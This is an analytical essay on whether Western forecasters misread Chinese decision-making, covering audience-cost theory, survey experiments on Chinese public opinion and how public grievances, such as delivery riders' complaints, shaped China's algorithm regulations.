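Most participants in these experiments were ordinary members of the public. An analyst who has spent twenty years reading Chinese regulations might reasonably object that the participants' answers have little bearing on her work.

Some evidence counts against a large gap between elites and the public. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer pooled 162 pairs of experimental results, each comparing political elites with ordinary citizens. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Where their attitudes to foreign policy differed, much of the gap came from the kind of people who become elites rather than from their expertise. But a member of parliament or a senior official is not necessarily a specialist in any one country.

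Specialist knowledge should reduce the perception of centralisation in particular. If outsiders make that error because they do not know how a government works, people who follow its ministries closely should make it less often. Sheehan's detailed account of how the CAC and other agencies draft AI rules is an example of such knowledge.

Expertise may offer less protection against exaggerating a rival's hostility. Jervis describes an experiment in which advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. He suspected that diplomatic training has a similar effect. British critics of appeasement in the 1930s were more likely than its supporters to have professional experience of foreign affairs, and they were right about Hitler. But before the First World War, permanent officials at the British Foreign Office had overestimated German aggressiveness. Training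 may have made these professionals more alert to aggressors without making them more accurate overall.

Power might add to the problem. *The Damocles Delusion* argues that feeling powerful leads people to see more threats, because they rely more on gut feeling. Its evidence includes experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites, and the language of American foreign policy officials during the Cold War. This would apply more to senior officials in Washington, and perhaps in Beijing, than to think tank analysts.

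None of these studies tests professional forecasters of China. None has them explain Chinese decisions whose causes are known, or compares their forecasts with what happened. The claim that a psychological bias makes forecasters overlook domestic pressures is therefore inferred from how other people behave. That inference is plausible for the perception of centralisation, but weaker when applied to people who study the Chinese bureaucracy for a living.

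Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, come closest to studying the right population. They conducted more than 50 interviews and surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy and national security professionals about China. They measured attitudes, which varied noticeably. The Wire China reported that Washington's foreign policy experts, when surveyed, disagreed sharply over whether China is a "whole-of-society threat" to the United States. Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, also dispute the belief that Americans share a single view of China. Critics who write about "the Western view" may be exaggerating the unity of Western analysts, much as they accuse those analysts of exaggerating China's.

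Career pressure, rather than misjudgment, may explain some of what analysts write about China. Many of the professionals whom Cerny and Truex studied perceived groupthink, or what some called "hawkflation", and about a quarter reported professional pressure. The Wire China reports that experts may shift what they say in public towards official policy. If so, an analyst who knows that two ministries are fighting over a rule might still present China as a unitary actor because editors and officials prefer a simpler story. Training her to recognise bias would then do very little to change what she writes.

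### A general error, and perhaps a useful one

People misjudge the politics of domestic opponents as well as foreign rivals. Jervis noted that Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tended to see the other party as more disciplined and united. In labour disputes, each side may wrongly believe that a distant headquarters controls the other.

Elites also misread their own citizens. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), by Kertzer and four co-authors, combines seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. They relied mostly on a stereotype of ordinary Americans and, to a smaller extent, assumed that the public agreed with them.

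If American elites can misjudge a public that they can poll every week, hostility or culture need not be the reason Western analysts misjudge Chinese public opinion. This makes the accusation against the analysts less damning. But they are also more likely to be wrong, because they have far less information about what Chinese citizens want, and still less about how much Chinese leaders care.

The political scientist Dominic Johnson defends suspicion more directly. In *Strategic Instincts* (2020), he argues that some biases, including the fundamental attribution error, survived because they help people and states compete. His main example is Britain in the 1930s, when Neville Chamberlain attributed Hitler's demands largely to Germany's circumstances and hoped that concessions would satisfy him. Winston Churchill attributed them to Hitler's character, and so prepared for the worst.

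Jervis had already set out the logic in 1968. Officials who overestimate hostility may be wrong more often and still lose less, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. If p is the probability that a rival is hostile, suspicion is the cheaper policy when:

p × cost of misplaced trust > (1 − p) × cost of needless suspicion

If misplaced trust would do nine times as much harm as needless suspicion, suspicion has the lower expected harm whenever the chance of hostility exceeds 10 per cent. Needless suspicion does more harm if it provokes an arms race or ends useful cooperation on AI safety, which can make trust the better choice.

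For at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War, most European statesmen believed that Bismarck was planning further aggression, although his main aim was to preserve the existing order. Churchill was right about Nazi Germany, but that does not show that he reasoned well. Jervis observed that Churchill did not examine each Nazi action with an open mind to see whether the appeasers' explanation fitted it better.

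Johnson's argument is strongest as advice about what a government should prepare for. It gives a forecaster no reason to overstate the probability of a hostile act, because the government can allow for the danger when it decides how to act on an honest estimate. It also doesn't justify the perception of centralisation, because even an official who is deeply suspicious of Beijing needs to know whether a threatening measure came from Xi, who can withdraw it, or from a ministry whose rivals may block it before it takes effect.

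## Do Chinese leaders pay a price at home for backing down?

A leader who can withdraw a threat on his own authority may still hesitate if people at home would punish him for it. Political scientists call this punishment "audience costs", and have argued for three decades about how large these costs are and whether they apply to leaders who never face an election.

### Fearon's model

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modeled a crisis as a war of attrition between two leaders. At every moment, each leader chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down gives up the disputed issue and incurs audience costs, which grow as the public confrontation goes on.

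A small illustration, with invented numbers, shows how this changes a leader's choice. Suppose a Chinese leader threatens to stop exporting a mineral unless Washington lifts a restriction on chips, and Washington refuses. Count giving way without any blame at home as zero. The leader expects that carrying out the threat would leave him 0.2 worse off than that, because of lost trade. If retreat costs him nothing at home, he backs down, since 0 is better than −0.2. If retreat costs him 0.3, he stands firm, since −0.2 is better than −0.3. In general, he stands firm when:

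audience cost of retreating > net cost of standing firm

If the audience cost starts at zero and rises by 0.1 with each week of public confrontation, he would still back down after one week. After three weeks he would stand firm, although standing firm is no more attractive than at the start.

The threat can also help Washington judge how determined the leader is. Suppose American officials do not know whether he would lose 0.2 or 0.5 by standing firm. A leader who would lose 0.5 would still retreat after three weeks, and he would have lost 0.3 by bluffing, so he has good reason not to make the threat. If the threat is still in place after three weeks, the officials can infer that they are probably dealing with the more determined leader, who would lose only 0.2.

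Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, distinguish two effects of a public threat. A leader can use one to show that he was already determined to fight, or he can give himself a motive to fight that he previously lacked. If both leaders commit themselves publicly before either learns how determined the other is, they may fight over something that was not worth a war.

In Fearon's model, publicly known military strength and interests have no direct effect on who backs down once the crisis has begun, because both leaders allowed for them before entering it. The leader with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to retreat. The same Chinese government could therefore accept a compromise in private and refuse it in public a month later.

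### Does an autocrat have an audience?

Fearon expected audience costs to be higher in democracies, since voters can remove a president who bluffs. Many scholars assumed that a dictator controls how long he stays in office and therefore cannot credibly put his job at risk. *Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks, 2008) replied that most autocrats depend on other powerful people who can remove them. Weeks set three conditions for audience costs, none of which requires elections or a free press. Some domestic group must be able and willing to act together against the leader, its members must think that retreating after a threat is worse than never making the threat, and foreigners must be able to see that the leader is vulnerable.

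The hardest part of removing a leader is getting his colleagues to act together. An official who wants the leader gone will join a plot only if he expects enough others to join, because a failed plot could end his career or his life. A leader who controls the secret police can find the plotters early, and if he also controls appointments, he can fill the top posts with people who would lose their jobs if he were removed. Nikita Khrushchev controlled neither well enough. His colleagues removed him in 1964 after securing the cooperation of the KGB, the Soviet security service, and nearly all of them kept their posts. Western newspapers had been reporting for years that his position was insecure, including after he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962.

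Weeks tested the argument on data about military disputes between states. Democracies were not significantly better at signalling resolve than most kinds of autocracy, including single-party states. The main exceptions were regimes she calls personalist, in which the leader controls the security services and high office depends on his favour.

Scholars have usually classed China as a single-party state, but Weeks wrote before Xi took power. By her argument, the more he controls promotions and the security services, the less he has to fear from colleagues. A forecaster who believes that Xi makes every important decision therefore has reason to discount punishment by the elite, though not necessarily public anger.

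*Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss, 2013) explains how public anger could serve as a signal. Anti-foreign protests are risky for an authoritarian government, and suppressing them is politically damaging. By tolerating them, leaders show foreigners that a concession could cause trouble at home. Stopping them suggests that leaders want to keep their options open. This signal may often be missing from disputes over AI, because a change in chip licensing is less likely than a disputed island to set off street protests.

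### What Chinese citizens think of a retreat

Survey experiments test a narrower point, whether Chinese citizens disapprove when their government abandons a commitment. In the largest experiment described here, Li and Dingding Chen surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in three waves (*Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, 2018).

The first two waves, in February and October 2014, included 3,261 people and repeated an experiment that the political scientist Michael Tomz had run in the United States. Everyone read that one country had invaded another. Some then read that their own government stayed out. Others read that their government threatened to push the invader back and then backed down, in some versions after moving or using its forces. The audience cost is the share of people who disapproved of backing down minus the share who disapproved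 of staying out.

| How far the government went before retreating | Rise in disapproval, China | Rise in disapproval, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal threat | 12 points | 16 points |
| Display of force | 7.5 points | 16 points |
| Use of force, none of its own soldiers killed | 6.8 points | 23 points |
| Use of force, some of its own soldiers killed | 13 points | 32 points |

The Chinese result for a verbal threat combines a 14-point rise in disapproval in October with a 5.6-point rise in February, when the sample was too small to distinguish the effect from zero.

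The American answers fit Fearon's assumption that backing down hurts a leader more at home as a crisis escalates, but the Chinese answers mostly don't. Li and Chen suspect that Chinese respondents gave their government some credit for showing military strength, even though it later withdrew. If so, Chinese leaders can back down after escalating more easily than American presidents can.

In the third wave, in May 2015, the researchers tested a more familiar kind of commitment by telling 2,114 people about a United Nations peacekeeping mission that eventually failed. Disapproval was no higher when China promised troops and kept its promise than when it never took part. When China promised troops but sent none, or withdrew them halfway through, disapproval rose by an average of 8.7 points. About 62 per cent of the people who explained their disapproval mentioned China's international reputation.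 Cooperative promises can evidently carry audience costs too, which matters for AI because much of what Beijing says abroad about it is promises to cooperate.

The wording of a threat also matters. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) ran two experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes, one using a hypothetical scenario and the other using reminders of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. A leader can apparently sound tough and still be free to back down if he doesn't say what he will do or when.

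How a leader describes the other side may limit his freedom to back down. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which leaders who invoked a foreign provocation faced more disapproval if they then failed to act toughly. Calling an American chip restriction a provocation could therefore expose Beijing to more public disapproval if it then backed down, even if it had made no explicit threat.

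### The trade war experiment

*Harnessing the Masses* (Yue 2021), a doctoral dissertation on Chinese public opinion, provides the evidence closest to a technology dispute. In August 2018, during the US-China trade war, 2,110 Chinese internet users each read about one of four ways it could end and rated the government's handling of it on a five-point scale.

| What the government did | Approval compared with conceding at once |
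|---|---|
| Promised to stand firm, then conceded in the talks | 0.09 higher (not statistically significant) |
| Promised to stand firm, suffered new tariffs, then conceded | 0.14 lower |
| Promised to stand firm and did so, despite the tariffs | about 0.5 higher |

Respondents clearly disliked the government yielding to Washington, but they do not seem to have punished it for breaking a commitment. The first row would show a fall in approval if they had, and it shows none. Respondents even thought the government looked tougher when it had talked tough before giving in. They were less forgiving when it conceded after letting the country suffer tariffs, but that case combines a broken promise with a pointless loss.

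This differs from Li and Chen's result, perhaps because the two experiments made different comparisons. Staying out of a war between two other countries is not humiliating in itself, so a government looks noticeably worse if it had threatened to intervene. Giving in to American tariffs may be humiliating whether or not anyone had promised to resist. If this is right, forecasters should pay less attention to whether Beijing has made a formal threat over chips and more to whether a compromise would look like surrender.

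Yue surveyed 1,398 people in January 2019, after the tariffs had taken effect, including 1,012 from the first survey. The gap in approval between standing firm and conceding after tariffs had shrunk from 0.63 to 0.40. Respondents had become more worried about the economy, and those with milder views of the United States now supported the two policies about equally. In Fearon's model, backing down hurts a leader more at home as a confrontation continues, but here it came to hurt less, at least with the public, because the damage from continuing was easier to see.

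### How leaders can make retreat cheaper

Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, examined what a Chinese leader could do to make a concession more acceptable at home. Their 2015 experiment described a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan. Approval of a concession rose if the leader threatened economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country, accepted United Nations mediation, or pointed out the harm a conflict would do to China's development. Approval fell, especially among nationalists and people with hawkish views, if he backed down after American military threats.

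American pressure can therefore be self-defeating if Chinese leaders care about public opinion. This is less certain for economic pressure, since the experiment was about military threats. Still, a concession on AI would probably be easier if Beijing could present it as good for Chinese development than if an American official had just demanded it on a short deadline.

Quek's later work looks at leaders who describe a retreat as a victory. HKU's *Faculty members* page summarises *Win-Win Deescalation* (2024), an experiment that he and John Koo ran in China during the trade war. Some of these "win frames" persuaded people that China had won, and so reduced public disapproval of backing down. But American claims of victory could undermine Beijing's account, even when the United States was the one backing down. An American president who boasts about a chip deal may make it harder for Xi to accept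 the next one.

A rival can also deliberately reduce the domestic penalty a leader faces for backing down. In *Untying Hands* (2022), another experimental study that HKU lists, Quek found that a state can do this by reassuring its opponent, appealing to shared norms, or making a counterthreat. Quek and Samuel Chan ran experiments in China to test messages that the government uses to restrain anti-foreign feeling. The messages made people more willing to cooperate with a rival, but they did not always change how people felt, and they worked less well on the most patriotic respondents. *Deescalating a Trade War* (Quek and Yeung, 2026) examines how each side responds to the other's concessions. Critics have much less reason to call a Chinese concession a retreat if it follows an American one of similar size.

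China's past conduct suggests that its leaders do find ways to back down. *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* (Tønnesson, 2023) reviews three decades of disputes in the South China Sea and elsewhere. It argues that China tends to back down when it risks a major conflict, while keeping up heavy rhetoric, and advances when it expects little resistance. Leaders would behave this way if they had learned that the public tolerates bluster. So angry statements from Beijing are poor evidence that it will refuse a deal.

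### From disapproval to a political price

Snyder and Borghard doubt that audience costs matter much even in democracies. They examined crises since 1945, including Suez, the Iran hostage crisis and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any in which a leader's fear of being caught bluffing mattered. Leaders usually avoided clear threats. When they did threaten, they left the timing, the response or the trigger vague, so that they could later say the other side had not crossed the line or that some minor measure had fulfilled the threat. The public cared mainly about the policy and national honour, whether or not the leader had made a threat. In the few cases where audience costs played some part, the public was already hawkish.

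Chinese leaders may fear punishment at home for backing down even if their history shows no examples of it. A leader who expects to be punished for breaking a threat will avoid making threats he might not carry out, so no one will see him punished. Fear of audience costs might therefore affect what Beijing says more than what it does. A forecaster could detect this in official statements that sound severe but commit the government to nothing.

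The surveys also have weaknesses. Respondents in a censored country may hide their opinions, although 41 per cent of Li and Chen's 2014 sample were willing to say they disapproved of the government's actions in a hypothetical case. The sample was younger, better educated and more urban than China's population, and the data are more than ten years old.

A more serious problem is that the researchers told participants about the retreat in plain words. In a real dispute, people might rely on state media, which can call the retreat a victory or not report it. The experiments measure how people would react if they knew what had happened, and the government has considerable influence over whether they find out.

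Disapproval is also far from a loss of power. When the researchers asked people in the third wave what they would do if they were unhappy with a foreign policy, 40 per cent said they would do nothing, often because they thought their opinion did not count. Another 17 per cent said they would complain on social media, and 2 per cent mentioned protest. Half of the party members with university degrees said they would do something, but this includes complaining to friends.

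Party members were, if anything, more forgiving of a retreat. Their disapproval rose by about 6 points, compared with 11 among everyone else. This fits poorly with Weeks's argument that regime insiders are the ones who punish leaders for backing down, though ordinary members are very different from the few hundred senior figures who help choose China's leaders, and no survey reaches those figures. Li and Chen acknowledge that they do not know how leaders perceive public disapproval or respond to it.

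Even so, a leader who doesn't fear losing office can still care about being unpopular. Online anger could encourage protests or give his rivals an argument to use against him. The evidence makes it plausible that backing down does a leader modest political harm at home, but how much harm Xi and his colleagues expect is almost entirely unknown.

### Which AI commitments would be costly to break?

None of the experiments above tested how people judge a Chinese retreat over AI or chips. Tan's *Public Responses To Foreign Protectionism* comes closest. It found that American protectionism reduced Chinese citizens' support for trade, and it reported a similar result in parallel experiments on technology cooperation. It did not test what happens when a government backs down.

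In *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026) report a Carter Center poll of 2,506 Chinese adults, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Asked to choose a response to continued American limits on chip exports, 40 per cent preferred restrictions on rare earths, minerals that many high-technology products need, 35 per cent preferred more investment in Chinese chipmaking, and only 4 per cent chose negotiation. But 57 per cent expected the two countries to reach a balanced trade agreement eventually. People who would not choose talks as their first response might still accept the result of talks, so the 4 per cent figure does not measure audience costs.

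Any judgement about AI therefore has to extrapolate from findings about wars, island disputes and tariffs. These suggest that breaking a commitment hurts a leader at home if many people know about the commitment, can tell that the leader has broken it, and care about the result. China's AI commitments vary widely in how far they meet these three conditions.

Threats to retaliate come closest to what Fearon described. If Xi said publicly that China would stop exporting one rare earth unless Washington lifted a specific chip control by 1 March, everyone would know on 2 March whether he had followed through. The poll suggests that the public would support him, since 62 per cent wanted retaliation in a trade war even if it harmed China's economy. A ministry's warning that China will take "necessary measures" carries much less risk, because almost any response would fit those words and few people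 would connect the ministry's failure to act with Xi.

China's pledges of self-reliance in technology are well known and tied to national pride, but they rarely specify how much China must make for itself, or by when, so officials can describe a purchase of American chips as a temporary step towards independence. The pledge would be harder to set aside if the purchase looked like submission, for instance if Washington announced it as a Chinese concession. Concern about appearing to submit might be one reason Beijing discouraged Nvidia purchases, although security and industrial policy could also explain it.

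China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 has a deadline but no agreed measure of success. In 2030 officials could count patents, factory robots or users of Chinese models, and choose whichever ranking China leads. Missing the goal might make the leadership look less competent, but it would not be backing down, because no foreign government would have forced the failure on Beijing.

Xi's announcement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is closer to the promise of peacekeepers. He made it in person, before an international audience. If China later withdrew from the organisation or underfunded it, people who care about the country's reputation would have something specific to object to, though most of them would probably have to hear about it from abroad first.

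By contrast, revising technical rules usually carries little domestic risk. When the CAC softened its draft rules on generative AI, it had no threat or public promise to take back. Few citizens follow the filing procedures for algorithms or the standards for hidden labels, so ministries can revise them with little public attention. Forecasters can normally ignore audience costs when predicting the final text of such a rule. The exception would be a rule that Washington had publicly demanded Beijing drop, because even a sensible technical revision could then look like giving in.

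## Does public opinion move Chinese AI policy?

Chinese leaders can come under public pressure even when they have made no threat or promise that they could break. Popular nationalism could push them to be tougher on foreign governments and companies. Grievances about how a technology affects people's pay, privacy or children could push them to restrict Chinese companies. The same person can be proud of China's AI industry and furious with one of its firms for fining couriers who arrive late.

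A policy can match public opinion without being a response to it. Evidence of a response must show that the opinion came first and give some reason to think officials would otherwise have acted differently. Testimony from people who worked on the policy is stronger evidence.

### Is the public becoming more nationalist?

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, who co-wrote *Can China Back Down?*, found little evidence of rising nationalism in surveys of Beijing residents from 1998 to 2015. Young people in his data were becoming less nationalistic. Foreign commentators often say that nationalism is rising in China, especially among the young, and that it pushes the government into a harsher foreign policy. But according to ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings*, Johnston's research suggests that Xi's harsher foreign policy was not a response to rising nationalism at home. Beijing is richer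 and better educated than most of China, but a 2008 national survey using similar methods got almost identical results. A bigger limitation now is that the Beijing data end before the trade war and the American chip controls.

In 2019 Weiss pointed out that most surveys had measured nationalist identity, which is different from what people want their government to do. Someone can think China is no better than other countries and still want it to send troops to a disputed island. Using five surveys of ordinary citizens, internet users and elites, Weiss found that Chinese attitudes were more hawkish than dovish. For example, most respondents wanted higher military spending. These results do not necessarily contradict Johnston's, because younger people may have been more hawkish about policy than their elders without being more nationalist in identity.

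Internet users and elites were more hawkish than the general public. This makes it less clear that public opinion forces officials to take a hard line, because many officials may want one anyway.

More recent surveys show a confident public that distrusts the United States but is willing to deal with it. Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues' *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* reports a telephone survey of 1,002 adults between April and June 2025. Sixty-nine per cent said that China's unique character makes it the greatest country in the world, while 30 per cent said it is no greater than others. But 77 per cent agreed that China should be more willing to make decisions through the United Nations, even if it sometimes has to compromise. Older people were more likely to call China the greatest country and to want it to dominate world affairs. Those aged 18 to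 29 were the most in favour of sharing leadership.

In the same survey, only 17 per cent of respondents considered the United States a friend of China, yet most wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*).

The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* covers the following winter, when 73 per cent of respondents to the poll that asked about chip exports also considered the United States a threat to China's national security, up from 61 per cent in the summer. The size of the increase is uncertain because the summer survey was a pilot to refine the questions. Even in the winter, 68 per cent thought the two countries had a common interest in technological innovation. Younger respondents felt warmer towards the United States than older ones. Fewer of them supported retaliation in a trade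 war, 57 per cent compared with 63 per cent of people over 40, according to Zeller and colleagues.

These figures may already be out of date. The same project has since compared opinion before and after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, in findings presented at *Wary but Willing* (2026), an event held by the National Committee on United States–China Relations (NCUSCR).

Self-censorship is a problem for all these surveys. Patriotic answers are politically safe in China, so if fear distorts the results, it probably makes people look more nationalist than they are. But social media is a worse guide to public opinion. The Wilson Center's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* reports that survey respondents took less emotional positions than the Chinese internet would suggest. An analyst who judges the national mood from angry posts about a chip restriction will probably overestimate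 how much pressure the leadership faces.

### Does the state lead this feeling or follow it?

The Chinese government has powerful tools for stirring up and calming nationalist anger. Since 2008, party doctrine has called for "channelling" public opinion, which Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* compares to opening and closing the sluice gates of a dam. Propaganda officials can issue a stern statement, encourage prominent commentators or relax censorship. In 2016 they used state media and social media influencers to stir up anger at South Korea over an American missile defence system, and a long boycott of Korean goods and tourism followed.

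China's border disputes with India show that Beijing both encourages and restrains public anger. During a nonlethal standoff in 2017, it issued more than 20 official statements and warned that the public was losing patience. In 2020, after a clash that killed dozens of soldiers, it tried to limit what the public knew. If popular anger had been driving policy, Beijing should have said more after the deaths than it did in 2017.

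State-affiliated media also try to shape public opinion between crises. *Does Negative Propaganda against Foreign Rivals Cultivate Regime-Stabilizing Attitudes* analyses more than 800,000 posts by five news accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. About 154,000 were about foreign countries. Before 2020, between a quarter and a half of the state-owned outlets' posts in a typical month were negative about Western democracies. At Guancha, a private outlet that follows the official line, the share was usually above half, and generally above three quarters after the pandemic began.

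In the study's experiment with such material, Chinese participants who read a post about chaos in the United States thought less of Western democracy and were less interested in democratic reform, but their opinion of their own government did not improve significantly. Propaganda can therefore damage a rival's image without making people more loyal. The experiment did not measure whether the post made participants want a tougher policy.

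Scholars who think popular nationalism constrains Beijing can accept all of this, because nationalism that the state created can still restrict what it does later. A government that has taught its citizens for decades that Taiwan must rejoin China may find it hard to persuade them otherwise when it needs a compromise. Writers on the subject often call nationalism a double-edged sword for this reason. Yue also found that the state could rally nationalists behind hawkish policies, but that blind patriotism did not fully explain people's views.

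The Asan Forum's *Domestic Factors in China's International Relations Discourse* reports that most Chinese writers on foreign policy think internet users and the mass media have limited influence on it. Some may have professional reasons to take this view, because the Communist Party claims to guide public opinion.

Asia Society thinks the dispute cannot be settled while the party's deliberations remain secret, and that each side may be right about different cases. It suggests asking Chinese officials for an example of a concession that Xi wanted to make but public opinion prevented, along with evidence that he wanted to make it. A documented example would be more useful than another survey showing that people are angry.

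### How foreigners read Chinese anger

Chinese diplomats often cite public feeling as a reason they cannot compromise. Asia Society tested whether foreigners believe this claim in a 2022 experiment with 10,852 people in 11 countries and territories, including Japan, India, Australia and Vietnam. Respondents read about a secret crisis between their government and China, such as a collision between ships in disputed waters. They then learned that Beijing had made the crisis public, and read about either a threatening official statement, calls for war posted on the Chinese internet, or mass street protests.

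After the news, 43 per cent thought China more resolute and 39 per cent thought it less so. Vietnamese respondents tended to see online anger as a bluff, while Singaporeans took Chinese nationalism more seriously than anyone else. Nearly 20 per cent of all respondents became more supportive of sending military reinforcements, and 17 per cent became less supportive. Asia Society concludes that Chinese anger provokes foreigners more than it deters them, but the difference is small. In every version the Chinese government had publicised the crisis, so the experiment cannot separate reactions to public anger from reactions to Beijing's decision to encourage it.

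Western analysts face the same ambiguity when Chinese internet users attack an American technology company. The anger might limit what officials can do, or show what they have already decided to allow. It might also be a harmless outlet for discontent about something else.

### Has nationalist opinion come first in any AI case?

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the most obvious possible case of public opinion moving AI policy. It released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. On the same day its founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke at a meeting that Premier Li Qiang had called to discuss the government's plans for the year. Over the following week DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart, and Chinese social media filled with patriotic celebration. On 17 February Liang was among the entrepreneurs who met Xi.

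Senior officials had taken an interest in DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, before most of the public had heard of him. Public celebration of DeepSeek may have encouraged local governments to adopt its models quickly, but they also had reason to copy the national leadership's enthusiasm. Beijing had wanted China to lead the world in AI since 2017, so public pride in DeepSeek created no pressure to change policy.

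In the dispute over chips, public opinion seems to have followed policy. Beijing had already restricted rare earth exports in 2025 before Zeller and colleagues found that the public favoured such restrictions as a response to American chip limits. The researchers think people had seen the restrictions work and expected the government to use them again. The result shows that Beijing would have popular support for doing so, but not that public pressure caused the original restrictions.

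Nationalism also appears in China's AI rules. In the master's thesis *The Ideological Infrastructure of Chinese AI*, Amiel (2025) examines fifteen central government documents from 2022 and 2023 and argues that nationalism influenced which regulatory tools officials chose. The documents express the state's own nationalism and contain no evidence of what citizens demanded. Amiel also finds that oversight concentrates on systems that can influence public opinion, so the authorities were trying to control popular feeling at least as much as they were listening to it.

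### How delivery riders changed the algorithm rules

There is much better evidence that a domestic grievance changed an AI rule. By 2020 about six million people in China were delivering meals by electric bike or scooter, almost all for Meituan or Ele.me. The companies' algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, and set deadlines and pay. As the companies competed on speed, the deadlines became so short that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to avoid fines for late deliveries.

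*How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) and *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) reconstruct what happened next.

- September 2020: *Renwu*, a magazine belonging to a state-owned publisher, ran a long investigation called "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". It received more than three million views on Weibo within a month.
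- The next day: Ele.me offered customers a button to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of flexible time. Many critics thought the companies were passing the problem to customers.
- January 2021: an Ele.me rider set himself on fire over 5,000 yuan (about $770) in unpaid wages.
- July 2021: the State Council called on platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay. Seven agencies then told delivery companies not to use the "strictest algorithm" when setting deadlines.
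- August 2021: the CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms, with a clause on workers.
- March 2022: the final rules took effect.

The order of events fits the claim that the outcry produced the clause, but the best evidence is testimony from advisers who worked on the draft. They told Sheehan that they included protections for workers because of the article and the reaction to it. The clause also has little to do with the CAC's usual work of controlling online content, so it is hard to explain without some outside influence.

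The regulation as a whole began with official alarm about Toutiao, not with public pressure. Toutiao was a popular news app whose algorithm chose stories to suit readers' interests rather than the party's wishes. The party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, attacked this approach in December 2016, and regulators later suspended downloads of the app. The riders' supporters got a clause added to a regulation that the CAC already intended to write.

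In AGORA's English text of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), Article 20 requires companies that dispatch workers to protect their rights to pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that govern orders, pay, working time and rewards. Other articles address complaints that ordinary users might make by letting people switch off personalised recommendations, forbidding companies to lead children into online addiction, and banning unfair price discrimination. No evidence comparable to the advisers' testimony links these other articles to a particular outcry, and Sheehan associates the ban on price discrimination with the government's wider crackdown on technology companies in 2021.

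Article 20 is vague and sets no minimum fee or maximum number of hours. The rules provide fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for breaking certain articles, such as the one that gives users an off switch. Article 20 is not among them, so regulators have to rely on other laws to enforce it. The main article on acceptable content is also left out, so the omission does not mean that officials cared less about riders.

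The companies responded. Meituan said in its public filing with the CAC that its algorithm produces four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. An engineering manager at one of the companies told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. It is less clear whether riders' lives improved, and anecdotal evidence suggests the work is still exhausting and insecure.

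People who think the top leadership decides can point to the timing of the article, which appeared just as the government was turning against large technology companies. Within months the government had cancelled Ant Group's stock-market listing, and it later fined Meituan $530 million. State television also criticised the delivery platforms, while police detained riders who organised strikes. Sheehan and Du think the same article might have been too inflammatory a few years earlier. On the top-down view, the leadership decided that platforms were a legitimate target, and the public influenced only the form of the punishment.

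That is probably right about the limits of public influence, but a forecaster who knew only about the crackdown could not have predicted that rules designed for news feeds would also cover couriers' rest.

### Face swaps, gig work and companion chatbots

Events followed the same order in two earlier episodes, although the evidence of causation is weaker. In February 2019 an internet user replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The video spread quickly and drew complaints about copyright and consent. In April a legislative subcommittee announced a ban on using technology to fabricate someone's likeness, and explained that some ministries had raised the problem of face swapping.

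In August 2019, a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store, and users began to worry about their privacy. In November, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued rules that required labels on deceptive synthetic video and audio. Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a hasty response to the anger about Zao. The CAC monitors and censors online discussion, so it may notice public complaints sooner than other agencies.

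Later cases are harder to interpret because officials had more reasons to act. By June 2026 China had adopted new rules for platform workers, who still had many of the problems that *Renwu* described. But The Next Web argues that the rules are also economic policy. China has about 200 million people in flexible employment, and the government wants households to spend more. Workers who earn little and have no social insurance cannot do that. China might have adopted the rules even if no one had complained.

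The July 2026 measures on human-like AI are similarly hard to attribute to public opinion. Parents may well worry about children becoming attached to companion chatbots, but the 2022 rules had already forbidden recommendation services to lead minors into online addiction. Regulators could extend that policy to a new product without a public outcry, so the measures would be evidence of public influence only if their drafters or the text indicated that public concern played a part.

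### What do Chinese people think of AI?

Chinese people are generally far more positive about AI than Americans. In an online survey by the polling company Ipsos in 2024, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Online samples in China tend to include too many urban and educated people, who may have benefited most from the technology. AI has also changed a great deal since 2024.

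Smeltz and colleagues asked about technology more broadly in a 2025 telephone survey. 76 per cent of respondents said that technology and innovation were very important to China's global influence, almost as many as said so of military strength. Support for AI may therefore partly reflect national pride.

Such broad questions reveal little about what would make people angry. Millions of Chinese customers liked cheap, fast meal delivery and were still appalled to learn how the algorithms affected riders. But general enthusiasm gives officials a reason to fix a particular abuse without slowing the industry, which is roughly what they did with Article 20.

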